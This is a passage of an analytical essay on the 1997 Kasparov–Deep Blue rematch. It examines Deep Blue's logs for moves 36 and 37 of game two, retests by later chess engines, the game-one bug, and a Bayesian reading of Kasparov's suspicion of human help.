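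The 6 in `10(6)` is harder to interpret. Hyatt tentatively thought that Deep Blue searched ten plies on its general-purpose processors and six more on the chess chips, sixteen in total. But Campbell and colleagues give an average total depth of 12.2 plies for a three-minute search, and Deep Blue was just starting its twelfth after three minutes here. The 10 is therefore more likely to be the full depth, with the chips handling the last part of it. Either figure excludes the extra plies that Deep Blue spent on forcing lines. Crafty needed a nominal depth of 23 to reject Qb6, but as Hyatt points out, later programs skip large parts of the search, so their depths are not comparable with those of 1990s programs.

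### Three minutes or fifteen?

Schaeffer and Plaat wrote soon after the match that Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on Be4 and changed its principal variation many times. The log records three minutes and 19 seconds, and only one change of first move in the last four search depths.

Schaeffer and Plaat may have been thinking partly of move 36. In a forum post, *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) reports that according to the logs Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on that move. People often confuse moves 36 and 37, and a long, unsettled search fits Schaeffer and Plaat's description better than the search for move 37 does. But the two searches together took only a little over ten minutes, so this explanation does not fully resolve the conflict.

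The log is the better source for the time, if it is genuine. Schaeffer and Plaat gave a round figure and wrote before IBM had published the logs. Changing the time afterwards would also have been risky for IBM, because Kasparov and his team could see how long the machine took over each move and could easily have noticed a difference of twelve minutes.

The last line of the entry for move 37 ends with `3/37:56`. This probably means that Deep Blue had three moves left before the time control at move 40, and 37 minutes and 56 seconds to play them. If so, it could have searched for much longer, and Newborn's criticism that the machine played faster than it needed to would apply here.

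The move that Kasparov took as a sign of deep understanding may have depended partly on how long Deep Blue searched. When Hyatt ran the position, his program switched back and forth between Qb6 and Be4, and he concluded that the choice depended mostly on when the search stopped. Another participant in the discussion guessed that Deep Blue might have gone back to the queen move with more time.

### Why move 36 seemed more suspicious

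Mader gives the time that Deep Blue took on move 36 but not its scores, so it is unclear when 36.axb5 overtook the alternatives, and by how much. Deep Blue normally took extra time only when a search was unsettled, and it spent about twice as long on move 36 as on move 37. It therefore probably switched its preferred move during this search too.

Programmers were already interested in move 36 in 1997. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a forum thread from that October called "Let's analyze move 36". By 2006 Mader knew that some programs could find 37.Be4, but had never heard of one that chose 36.axb5.

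Mader then tried to have two commercial programs search as many positions as Deep Blue had. At 130 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have covered about 55 billion in seven minutes. Fritz 9 took 21 hours to examine 75 billion, and Deep Shredder 9 took 47 hours to examine 66 billion. Both still ranked 36.Qb6 first. Shredder ranked 36.axb5 second, and Fritz ranked it fourth.

Mader thought this was odd because newer programs should have had better evaluations and more efficient searches, so with the same amount of work they should have done at least as well as Deep Blue. It also seemed strange that Deep Blue's 36.axb5 fitted so neatly with 37.Be4, which is hard to foresee a move earlier.

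The argument holds only if two programs that examine the same number of positions search equally well, but they may examine very different positions. Hyatt says that nobody else extended forcing lines quite as Hsu did, because it took too much computation and was too complicated. Deep Blue's evaluation was also unusual. It gave a rook extra credit when a file opened, and 36.axb5 opened the a-file for two rooks.

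The programs' analysis also makes their disagreement with Deep Blue look smaller. Fritz's score for 36.Qb6 fell from +2.00 to +1.04 as it searched deeper. Shredder's fell from +1.39 to +0.52, with much of the drop at the last depth it reached. Neither program's final line wins both pawns. Fritz's was 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qf2 axb5 39.Be4. The queen goes to b6 and back to f2, and the bishop then moves to e4, leaving White's pieces and pawns exactly where Deep Blue put them. In Shredder's final line, the queen also retreats on move 38 instead of taking the second pawn.

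### What other programs chose

Programmers have tested both positions many times since. The scores in the table come from the end of each test, and a dash means the tester did not report a figure.

| Move | Program | Year of test | Search time | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Fritz 9 | 2006 | 21 hours | Qb6 | +1.04 |
| 36 | Deep Shredder 9 | 2006 | 47 hours | Qb6 | +0.52 |
| 36 | Toga | 2008 | 1 hour 49 minutes | axb5 | +0.80 |
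| 36 | Komodo 8 | 2015 | 2 minutes 15 seconds | axb5 | +0.84 |
| 36 | Houdini 4 | 2015 | – | axb5 | – |
| 36 | Stockfish 6 | 2015 | – | axb5 | – |
| 37 | Crafty | 2012 | 32 seconds | Be4 | +0.70 |
| 37 | Program on Kasparov's laptop | 2017 | under 10 seconds | Be4 | – |
| 37 | Rebel 8.0 | 2021 | 1 hour, on an emulator | Be4 | – |
| 37 | Fritz 5.32 | 2021 | – | not Be4 | – |
| 37 | Stockfish 14.1 | 2021 | – | Be4 | +2.28 |

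Dann Corbit tested move 36 with Toga and posted the results in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* (2008), another forum discussion. It is the most useful test of the move because the output shows how the program's evaluation changed. After five seconds Toga scored 36.Qb6 at +1.74. At the next depth the score was only +0.87, and the principal variation had become 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4, with Black's queen coming to e5 and then giving check on h2. Nunn had described this counterplay in his notes.

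The chess program Toga switched to 36.axb5 after four minutes and 18 seconds and never switched back. Its predicted continuation was 36...axb5 37.Be4, so it found both disputed moves in a single search.

This answers Mader's main doubt. An ordinary program could choose 36.axb5 within minutes for a reason that looks like human caution. Toga only had to follow Black's attack far enough for the score to drop, which did not require a general sense of danger.

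In 2015 Albert Silver found that three of the strongest programs of the time, Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6, all chose the same move 36 as Deep Blue. But Komodo also rated 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.Be4 highly, at +0.97 against the best defence. Even after 37.axb5 Rab8, White could have kept a large advantage with 38.Qc6 (+1.82), and would have gone wrong only by taking the second pawn with 38.Qxa6. The move 36.Qb6 was therefore less of a test than people thought, because a program could play it and still avoid that mistake.

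In his essay for *Time*, Kasparov wrote that no other chess program in the world could correctly evaluate the consequences of what Deep Blue had done. A programmer called dkl doubted this and in 2021 revived a 2009 discussion by describing an experiment in *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*. He ran Rebel 8.0, a commercial program released in 1996, for an hour in DosBox, which imitates an old PC. Rebel chose 37.Be4, the move Deep Blue had played. Fritz 5.32 did not find it.

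dkl had not worked out how long Rebel would have needed on a PC of 1996, and it might have been far too long for a tournament game. Still, Deep Blue was much faster than any PC. He suspected that Kasparov had formed his idea of computers from Fritz, which he called a notorious pawn grabber. The test fits that suspicion, since the two programs disagreed about the very move that convinced Kasparov something was wrong.

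Kasparov had already changed his mind in *Deep Thinking*, four years before dkl's experiment. He reported that the modern program on his laptop "slightly favors" 37.Be4. He wrote that within five years commercial programs could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, and that he owed the team an apology.

Jouni Uski replied to dkl with an analysis by Stockfish 14.1, the newest program in the table. It scored 37.Be4 at +2.28 and 37.Qb6 at +0.64, and rated its third and fourth choices as exactly equal. Programs use different scales, so +2.28 cannot be compared directly with Crafty's +0.70, but the gap between the two moves in Stockfish's own list is large. The grandmasters who admired 37.Be4 in 1997 may have judged it more accurately than Kasparov did in 2017, or than Hyatt did when he called the two moves close.

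Programs can also reject the queen move because they misjudge the position it leads to. Crafty's predicted line was 37.Qb6 Rxa2 38.Rxa2 Ra8 39.Ra5 Rxa5 40.bxa5 Qb8, which it scored at only +0.51. Corbit examined the ending that follows if White then exchanges queens, leaving each side with a bishop and pawns. After almost 50 hours, the program Rybka 3 scored that ending at +3.50, normally a winning advantage. In Stockfish's line, Black avoids the ending by playing 39...Qf8 instead of exchanging rooks. So Be4 was probably the better move, but Crafty may have preferred it for the wrong reason, and the same could be true of Deep Blue.

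### Testing Benjamin's claim about the logs

Benjamin argued against human intervention on the grounds that the logs show every move as the machine's principal variation just before it was played. This is true of move 37, as Be4 was the first move of the principal variation at 182 seconds and again at 199.

But Benjamin said "every move", and the last move of game one may be an exception, because the bug made Deep Blue play 44...Rd1 instead of the rook check its search had selected. If the log shows the rook check as the final choice, then 44...Rd1 was not the principal variation just before Deep Blue played it. If the bug also put 44...Rd1 into the log, Benjamin's statement is literally true, but a move could appear in the log without the search having preferred it. Either way, his statement is weaker evidence than he suggested.

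Moves from the opening book are another exception, but Benjamin surely meant only the moves that the machine calculated.

The bug is a poor explanation for 37.Be4, since Hoane had fixed it before game two. The log also shows no last-second switch like the one Campbell described from game one. Deep Blue had found Be4 and compared it with every other legal move before it ran out of time.

### How strong is the case for a human helper?

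The accusation depended on the idea that no computer could have chosen these moves. The retests make that idea very hard to believe, but they do not show that Deep Blue chose the moves itself. Komodo and Stockfish came many years later, and they evaluate and search positions differently from Deep Blue. Rebel is better evidence because it dates from the period of the match, but it was also a different program. These programs would have given the same results even if a grandmaster had secretly told the IBM team to play 37.Be4.

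The log is more direct evidence, but it comes from the side Kasparov suspected. IBM could have altered it before printing, as Deep_Port suggested, but a forger would have had to fabricate more than the final "Be4". The log shows Deep Blue first choosing the popular move, predicting a defence that Crafty would also predict fifteen years later, and switching moves after the score dropped. Kasparov's side received the game-two log soon after the match, when most people still thought a computer should play Qb6.

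The IBM team could have produced a realistic log by rerunning Deep Blue on the position until it chose Be4. But that would have worked only if Deep Blue could find the move itself, and then the team would have had much less reason to get it from a person.

A subtler kind of cheating is harder to exclude. Someone could have watched the machine's two leading candidate moves and stopped the search when the better one was ahead. Their scores were only five hundredths of a pawn apart, and the log of such a search might look normal. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and Deep Blue's time control was designed to stop searches automatically. Deep Blue also spent three minutes on the move, which was close to its average.

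IBM could have made the log much more convincing in 1997. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a press report written at the end of the match, says that IBM officials agreed on the Saturday to give a neutral party a copy of the logs. Comparing that copy with the published version would have shown whether anyone changed the log later, but not whether it was genuine to begin with. Nobody seems to have reported such a comparison. The forum member sje, who was sure neither side had cheated, thought IBM should have displayed the log on monitors during play. This would have left almost no time to alter it, but would also have shown Kasparov's team what the machine was calculating, unless they had agreed not to look.

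In the same press report, Kasparov says there is "probably no way to prove" that Deep Blue was making a particular move. He was strictly right, since even a perfect log could not rule out every kind of interference, but this is true of every move the machine made. For move 37, the detailed log and the agreement of other programs make it very likely that Deep Blue chose the move by itself. It probably chose 36.axb5 by itself as well, but that conclusion depends more on the later programs and on a search time that Mader read from IBM's logs.

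## Did the bug in game one affect the rest of the match?

Deep Blue's bug is more famous than its logs, because many people think it cost Kasparov the match. Nate Silver popularized this idea in *The Signal and the Noise*. His explanation has four steps:

1. Kasparov took 44...Rd1, the random rook move at the end of game one, for a sign of superior intelligence.
2. He therefore went into game two with too high an opinion of Deep Blue.
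3. That opinion led him to misjudge game two and resign a position he could probably have drawn.
4. He never got over it, and his play declined in the remaining games.

Kasparov said he trusted the machine too much at the end of game two, but it is much less clear that the rook move in game one was the reason.

### How the story spread

Hsu had described the bug in his book ten years earlier, but few people noticed. In the passages quoted in Hyatt's forum thread, he treats it as a nuisance that had bothered the team for a month. The book's section called "A Bad Move That Wins" is about a different move, 45.Ra6, the mistake Deep Blue made just before Kasparov resigned game two.

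Silver connected the bug to Kasparov's defeat, and his interview with Campbell made the story more credible. The Washington Post reported the story in September 2012, and technology sites followed. Ubergizmo (2012) found it ironic that a glitch had produced one of the most important moves of the two matches. But Deep Blue was losing game one anyway, so the move could be important only if Silver was right about its effect on Kasparov.

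In October 2014, Silver's website FiveThirtyEight released a 17-minute film about the match, directed by Frank Marshall. In it, Silver says that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". In *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Friedel (2014) recommended the film but did not endorse this claim. He told readers to judge for themselves whether it was justified, and reprinted some analysis from 1997 to help them. Friedel had been in the hotel room with Kasparov, so he could have confirmed the claim himself.

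Some later accounts kept the claim tentative, including Wikipedia's article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, which in January 2021 still used the word "suggests" for Silver's view of the connection. Others were more confident. Boyd says in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, a 2015 University of Houston radio piece, that the move "clearly had an impact on Kasparov", though he adds that nobody will ever fully understand how it affected Kasparov's play. He also describes Kasparov wondering whether Deep Blue had thrown the game to confuse him or make him overconfident. The only source Boyd lists is Silver's chapter, so the piece adds no independent evidence.

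### Two moves become one

Some press coverage also got the move wrong. Finley (2012) says in *Wired* that the computer made a sacrifice either at the end of the first game or at the beginning of the second, "depending on who's telling the story". He writes that Kasparov thought this move too sophisticated for a computer and suspected human intervention, and that one of the designers had now revealed that it was a bug.

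No single move was both a sacrifice caused by the bug and the reason people accused IBM of cheating. The bug caused the rook move in game one, 44...Rd1, but that move was not a sacrifice, and the accusation of cheating was about game two. Finley supports his version with Seirawan's remark about an "incredibly refined move" made to defend while Deep Blue was ahead. But Deep Blue was badly behind when it played 44...Rd1, so Seirawan must have meant a different move.

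Three years later, TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* repeated the mistake, citing *Wired*. It reports that one move seemed so unlike a machine's that Kasparov was sure the IBM team had cheated, and that the move may have been random. Twardy (2021), in a blog post written partly from memory, goes further, saying the random move caused Kasparov to panic and resign.

Ubergizmo correctly placed the glitch at move 44 of game one within weeks of the book's publication. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* traces Kasparov's accusations to a move in game two, which it describes as Deep Blue refusing bait.

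Kasparov accused IBM of cheating over moves 36 and 37 of game two, and Hoane had fixed the bug the night before that game. The log shows Deep Blue calculating 37.Be4 for more than three minutes, and it probably calculated 36.axb5 as well. Kasparov was probably wrong to deny that a program could find those moves. The merged version changes his mistake, because in it a random move makes him accuse IBM, and the lesson is that people see intelligence in noise. If the bug had produced moves 36 and 37, he would have been right that the machine's normal play could not explain them, and its builders would deserve no credit for the moves that most impressed grandmasters.

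### What Kasparov believed after game one

Nunn's notes on the game, from a ChessBase database dated November 1997, lend a little support to Friedel's story that Kasparov's team thought the rook move came from deep calculation. At move 44, Nunn refers readers to "Frederic's piece" for an analysis of the alternative, the rook check on f5. So Friedel had apparently written about that check long before Silver or Hsu published their books.

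Nunn's own analysis also makes the team's theory look less far-fetched. His main line is 44...Rf5+ 45.Ke3 Rf3+ 46.Ke2 Rxc3. Black has won the bishop, but White's pawns advance with 47.f7 Rd8 48.g7, and one becomes a queen on move 53. The line runs to move 58, and 12 of Black's 15 moves are checks. Deep Blue searched forcing lines like this especially deeply, so it was at least conceivable that it had searched far enough to find that 44...Rf5+ lost.

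Nunn doesn't seem to have found 44...Rd1 mysterious, though. He did not mark it as a mistake, and he praised Kasparov for playing the game well "from both the chess and the psychological point of view".

Hyatt's first posts in the 2012 discussion give the theory some unexpected support. Before he accepted that there had been a bug, he tried to explain 44...Rd1 as the result of a very deep search. A member called syzygy pointed out that this made it easier to believe that Kasparov's team had done the same.

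This is a fair point about the first step of Silver's explanation. According to syzygy, Hyatt had said a serious bug was about as likely as a coin landing on its edge. Anyone who rules out a bug has to assume that the program was working correctly when it chose the move.

But Hyatt never accepted the other steps. He called the claim that the move had unsettled Kasparov "idle speculation", and thought it a stretch to blame a strange move in the first game for an opening mistake in the sixth. Syzygy accused him of changing his objection after losing the argument about the bug. Hyatt replied that he had rejected both claims all along, although in his first post, as syzygy quoted it, he disputed only the claim about the random move. Even if Hyatt did change his objection, his doubts about the move's effect on Kasparov still stand.

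There seems to be no record from May 1997 of Kasparov discussing move 44. Hyatt wrote that he had never seen him say anything of the kind, and another member, lmader, could not remember any interview in which Kasparov said game one had troubled him. In his essay for *Time* that month, Kasparov wrote that his anti-computer strategy had "worked perfectly in Game 1". He is unlikely to have described the game that way if he had come to see its last move as proof of a superior opponent, unless he had changed his mind again by then.

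Kasparov's good mood after game one is weaker evidence than it looks that the bug did not affect him later. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant, answering questions in the auditorium and enjoying the applause, and Hyatt remembered him as "all grin". But he and Friedel had not yet analysed the move at the hotel, so a theory that occurred to him that night could not yet have affected his mood.

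### Would he then have been surprised by game two?

Kasparov's behaviour the next day is more informative. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov knew lures that computers always fell for, and that he set one in game two and waited. At move 36, the obvious bait was two pawns that Deep Blue could win with its queen. The catch was Black's pawn advance to e4 on his third move of the expected line. If Kasparov had seriously believed that the machine could see a mate twenty moves away, he would not have expected it to miss that advance.

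The same problem arises with 37.Be4, the move that blocked the pawn. If Kasparov thought Deep Blue calculated that deeply, he could easily have explained the move by saying the machine had calculated that Black would get too much in return for the pawns. He had explained its pawn sacrifice in 1996 in much the same way. Instead, he said that no computer could have made such a decision and hinted that a person had.

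One could reply that calculating a forced mate is different from judging vague counterplay. A program might calculate checks and captures to a great depth and still misjudge how dangerous an active queen and bishop are. Kasparov could have believed that Deep Blue had seen the distant mate and still been astonished by 37.Be4. But that would weaken Silver's explanation, because Kasparov could then have inferred little from the belief he supposedly formed after game one about the kind of play that upset him in game two.

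In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov recalls wondering during game two how the machine from game one could be playing like this. This suggests that the first game had left him with a low or at best ordinary opinion of Deep Blue, but Silver's account requires him to have started the second game already in awe of it.

The bug might also have harmed Kasparov in a simpler way, by keeping him up late. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night analysing the move. No one has said how late Kasparov went to bed, but if the story is true and he stayed up with them, he may have been tired during his long and unpleasant defence the next day.

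### The resignation

Campbell's theory was that Kasparov resigned without seeing the draw because he overestimated Deep Blue and assumed it would not allow one. But Campbell also said that "we'll never know unless Kasparov says himself".

In the same programme, Greengard relayed Kasparov's denial that the rook move had affected him, but agreed with the rest of Campbell's theory. He said that against a human, Kasparov might have suspected a miscalculation and tried the checks, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". He thought Kasparov's confidence had broken in game two, when the machine refused the bait and played a very strong move.

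*Deep Thinking*, which Greengard helped Kasparov write, explains the resignation in much the same way. It says Kasparov trusted Deep Blue because the machine had played well in game two and because computers are good at calculating long series of checks. Both reasons would have been just as convincing if Deep Blue had played the right move at the end of game one.

Kasparov's denial that the bug in game one misled him is not conclusive, since few champions would want to admit that a software fault had fooled them. But he was willing to admit that he misjudged the machine when he resigned game two, so embarrassment alone does not explain the denial.

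Syzygy thought the bug might still partly explain the resignation, and lmader allowed that it could have caused some of the doubt. Nothing rules this out. A belief Kasparov held for one night could have made him slightly more willing to trust the machine the next day, even if he had stopped thinking about the rook move. But he said nothing at the time to suggest this, and the effect would have been small compared with that of the game he had just played.

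### Games three to five

The last step of Silver's explanation is that Kasparov declined after game two. Foo's programme calls the rest of the match "a landslide", which is wrong. Kasparov drew the next three games and had the better chances in all of them. Schaeffer and Plaat, who attended the match, describe the games and his mood afterwards:

| Game | On the board | Kasparov afterwards |
|---|---|---|
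| 3 | He built up a dominating position, then sacrificed a pawn. The players soon exchanged queens, and he never had serious winning chances. | Agitated, and talking about game two |
| 4 | He escaped from a cramped position and gained a large advantage. Short of time, he went into an endgame that looked winning, but Deep Blue held the draw. | Quiet and dejected, and oddly indifferent to the wins he might have missed |
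| 5 | He played the opening without energy but later took the initiative. Deep Blue saved itself with a perpetual check. | Respectful of the machine, without his usual fire |

Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov played better chess over the whole match but failed to use his opportunities. They report that analysis after game four found at least one win he had missed. Albert Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, reviewed the games with a modern chess program and the computer logs, and also found a missed win.

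The forum post *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches* also turns each side's mistakes into an overall rating. Kasparov averaged 2658 in the 1997 match, only three points lower than the year before. Deep Blue averaged 2837, an improvement of 124. By these ratings, Kasparov played about as well as he had when he won in 1996.

Comparing his 1996 and 1997 averages doesn't settle whether he got worse during the 1997 match. A terrible first game, rated at 2168, pulls his 1996 average down a lot. His 1997 average includes game one, which he had nearly won before the bug appeared. A player can also keep up his overall accuracy and still miss his few chances to win.

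Kasparov himself thought his play had declined, and he blamed game two. He wrote in *Time* that it "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating as he usually did. After the last game he said he had never recovered from it. He had a motive to blame game two, because he suspected IBM of cheating in that game. But Schaeffer and Plaat, who had no sympathy for the accusation, noticed the change in him at the same point in the match.

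Game two plausibly had this effect because Kasparov had been outplayed in the kind of position he had aimed for, and then learned that he had resigned a drawn game. Schaeffer wrote in an article for the University of Alberta at the end of May that Kasparov discovered after game two how little he knew about his opponent.

Kasparov had recovered from a similar shock before. According to TIME, Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in 1996 made him feel he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He lost that game, decided the machine had only calculated further than other computers, worked out its priorities and adjusted his play. In 1997 he never found a satisfying explanation for game two, so he couldn't adjust in the same way.

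Kasparov's openings made the match harder for him. In game four he chose one that he had never played in a tournament, and in game six one that he rarely used. The Independent's chess column blamed his "ill-conceived attempt" to get Deep Blue out of its opening book. The bug can't have caused this policy, because he had planned before the match to avoid his usual style.

Fatigue probably mattered too. When a forum member suggested that more rest days would have changed the result, Hyatt replied that there had been rest days after every couple of games, at Kasparov's request. The players therefore met on pairs of consecutive days, and Kasparov lost on the second day of the first and third pairs. On the second day of the second pair, he ran short of time and missed a probable win. But he also had the disadvantage of playing Black in all three of those games, so we can't tell from the schedule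 alone how much tiredness affected his play.

By game six he also had a more recent disappointment. The Independent's columnist, writing about the end of the match, thought it was game five that "really stifled Kasparov's spirit". Deep Blue was about to lose a pawn, which would leave Kasparov with a pawn running towards promotion. The machine let it advance, attacked his king with a rook and a knight, and brought its own king forward at the critical moment, a move the columnist gave two exclamation marks. Kasparov could not escape the perpetual check. He resigned game six the next day after 19 moves, and CyberTimes quoted his explanation: "I lost my fighting spirit."

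## How Kasparov reasoned from the moves to a mind behind them

Kasparov had to infer what kind of opponent he was facing almost entirely from its moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had analysed this sort of reasoning in 1971, and his main example was a person playing chess against a computer.

### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances for predicting what a machine will do. From the physical stance, you use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would be extremely laborious for a chess move, but it tells you that an unplugged computer won't reply. From the design stance, you use your knowledge of how the program works and assume it is working properly. From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player with information and goals, and expect it to make the best move it can.

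In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance as a procedure. You work out what the machine ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, you might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would later lose a rook and doesn't want to. You start by assuming the machine is perfectly rational, and lower your estimate if it acts less rationally than that.

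By 1971 Dennett thought that the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope, he wrote, was to treat such a machine much like an intelligent human. Anti-computer play instead relies, at least in a general way, on the design stance. This approach had worked for Kasparov against Deep Blue in 1996. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, his essay for *Time* on that match, he wrote that he "could figure out its priorities" and that the machine couldn't do the same to him.

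But even then, Kasparov did not always keep to the design stance. Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in the first game stunned him until he learned that it had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back.

Treating Deep Blue as a player with purposes was not itself a mistake. Dennett (2020) does the same in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s. His example is from 1996, when Deep Blue took a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king. Dennett says that only Deep Blue had worked out that it had time to do this, and that the watching grandmasters would never have dared.

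### Assuming that every move has a reason

Strong players ask what their opponent's last move is for. This is an excellent habit against another grandmaster, because missing a real threat can lose the game, while looking for one that isn't there takes only a few minutes.

People can also decide that a move means little. In the 1996 match Kasparov slightly changed the order of well-known opening moves. Deep Blue could not connect the new position with its stored ones, so it started calculating and failed to find a good plan. Kasparov wrote that a human would have wondered "What's Garry up to?", judged the change meaningless and moved on. But that judgement depends on knowing how other players think, and Kasparov knew much less about Deep Blue than about human opponents.

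Dennett points out that when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that they lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later question whether they are rational. The theory about 44...Rd1 fits this description. The move looked suicidal, so Kasparov's team reportedly explained it by crediting Deep Blue with extra information, namely that the alternative led to a distant mate.

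You can make nearly any move look sensible in this way if you can attribute whatever beliefs you need to the player. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical paper inspired by Dennett, makes the related point that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. It also questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

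Looking for a reason behind a move fails most obviously when the machine has malfunctioned. Dennett says that only the physical stance lets us predict malfunctions. The fault at move 44 doesn't quite fit this, because the hardware was apparently fine and the computer followed its code, which didn't do what its programmers intended. To predict the move, Kasparov would have needed the code itself. Even a very good general knowledge of chess programs would not have been enough.

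A computer's reason for a move can also be much narrower than a human's. Seirawan explained in *Inside Chess* that a computer "looks at each position as if it were unique" and has no prejudices about previous ideas. A human who played 36.axb5 and then 37.Be4 would probably have planned them together. Deep Blue searched again before the second move and at first preferred a different one. Kasparov inferred a sense of danger, but the log shows a lead of a twentieth of a pawn.

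In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system's behaviour and compares two descriptions of it, as a "device" that follows a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs or as an "agent" that pursues a goal. In their test, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons, and the observer has to decide whether it is heading for one of them or following a rule such as "keep to the wall". The observer starts by giving both descriptions equal odds, then updates the odds according to how well each one predicts the triangle's path.

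At each step, their agents have some chance of picking a wrong action, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates. The observer can therefore explain one odd step as a mistake, without inventing a strange goal or hidden knowledge. Kasparov's team seems not to have allowed for such mistakes by Deep Blue.

### Move 44: a bug or a very deep calculation?

Bayes' rule, which Orseau and his colleagues used to update the odds, also applies to the rook move. Each explanation needs a prior, its probability before the move, and a likelihood, the probability of the move if the explanation were true. You multiply the two for each explanation and compare the results.

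The priors below are illustrative, and the likelihoods are a little less arbitrary. Deep Blue had 25 legal moves in the position, so a bug that picked one at random would choose 44...Rd1 one time in 25. If a very deep search had instead found that every move lost, and the program scored all losses equally, the moves would tie and it would again choose 44...Rd1 about one time in 25.

| | Bug | Very deep calculation |
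|---|---|---|
| Prior (chance that it decides any one move) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Likelihood of 44...Rd1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 25 |
| Prior × likelihood | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Resulting probability | 91% | 9% |

The move is equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't help decide between them. The bug was ten times as probable as the deep calculation before the move, and it still is afterward. Someone who began with the opposite odds would still be 91 percent sure of the deep calculation after the move, and might feel that the move had proved it.

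Kasparov's team may well have started from something like those opposite priors. They knew Deep Blue as a very powerful calculator and had seen nothing go wrong earlier in the game. IBM's team had more reason to think of bugs. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, they had needed two weeks to deal with the phantom queen and finished less than two months before the match. But that article appeared only after the match.

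Even so, Kasparov's team could have reasoned better that night from what they already knew about chess programs. A program normally prefers the slower loss, which here meant giving the check. Suppose there was only a one in ten chance that Deep Blue treated all losses alike, and that otherwise it would never have played 44...Rd1. The probability that it would play the move if it was calculating deeply then falls to 1 in 250. Someone who initially thought deep calculation ten times as probable as a bug should now consider the two equally likely.

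### Move 37: an ordinary program, a stronger machine or a human?

There are three explanations of 37.Be4 to compare. Deep Blue might have played like the commercial programs, only faster. It might have been a stronger kind of machine that evaluated positions much better. Or a human helper might have chosen the move.

The next table compares two imaginary observers, with illustrative numbers. Both give a human helper a 1 percent chance. The open-minded observer gives the stronger machine a 20 percent chance, while the sceptic gives it 0.1 percent.

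| Explanation | Chance of 37.Be4 if true | Open-minded: before | Open-minded: after | Sceptic: before | Sceptic: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.1% | 79% | under 1% | 98.9% | 15% |
| Stronger machine | 50% | 20% | 95% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Human helper | 50% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 77% |

The sceptic starts out no more suspicious of IBM than the open-minded observer, yet ends up fairly sure that a human chose the move. An ordinary program would hardly ever play 37.Be4, so that explanation becomes much less likely. The sceptic had already almost ruled out a stronger machine, so human intervention becomes the most likely explanation. To someone with these starting beliefs, every brilliant move by the machine looks like more evidence of a trick.

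In the table, the stronger machine and the human have the same chance of playing 37.Be4 because a good move looks much the same whoever finds it. Dennett called the best computer chess "well nigh indistinguishable from the best human chess" in his MIT Technology Review essay *Higher Games*, quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007). The one exception he made was that computers can't judge when to accept a draw. Kasparov didn't have even that clue in 1997, because the rules let IBM's team handle draws for the machine.

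Before the rematch, Kasparov probably thought a computer was unlikely to beat him, though his actual estimate can't be known. Boing Boing recalls asking him, for a 1996 book, when a computer might beat him or another human master. He said not until at least 2010, or "maybe never". In his essay after the 1996 match, he was more cautious and gave himself only "a few years left".

Experts in computing had made similar forecasts. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling an artificial intelligence class after the 1996 match that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans.

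Friedel had a more specific reason for doubt. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* reports his account of a position in which each side controlled the same number of squares. The grandmaster Walter Browne said that White was winning because it controlled more space. When Friedel pointed out that the numbers were equal, Browne said that some of the squares didn't count. Two years later the former world champion Max Euwe gave him almost the same answer. Friedel concluded that this kind of knowledge was too subtle to program. If Kasparov's own computer adviser believed that, Kasparov had little reason to expect a machine with good positional judgement.

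The sceptic's conclusion also depends on the claim that an ordinary program would almost never play 37.Be4. That claim was probably wrong, since Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, later found the move when given an hour. If an ordinary program had a 10 percent chance of playing it, the sceptic should put the chance of a human helper at only about 5 percent. He would still underestimate Deep Blue, but he would have no reason to accuse anyone.

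### What the missed draw should have changed

Kasparov thought that Deep Blue's failure to prevent a draw strengthened the case for a human at move 37.

Suppose an ordinary program and a machine with a human helper each had a 50 percent chance of missing the draw. The helper might have left the machine alone at the end, or watched and missed the draw like everyone else. The result then depends on how often a stronger machine would miss it. The figures below continue the previous example.

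| Chance that a stronger machine misses the draw | Human helper: open-minded | Human helper: sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking the draw into account | 5% | 77% |
| 40% | 6% | 78% |
| 2% | 51% | 83% |

If a strong machine almost never misses such a draw, even an open-minded observer should think a human helper slightly more likely than not. Kasparov seems to have reasoned roughly this way. But by the next day people had learned how hard the draw was to find, and a 40 percent chance that a strong machine would miss it fits what they knew much better.

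So the missed draw should have lowered Kasparov's opinion of how far ahead Deep Blue could calculate, which he had badly overestimated when he resigned. It should have had almost no effect on whether he thought a human had helped the machine.

### One bias, or one wrong model?

Kasparov's three main misjudgements did not all go in the same direction:

| Moment | What he inferred | What probably happened | Error |
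|---|---|---|---|
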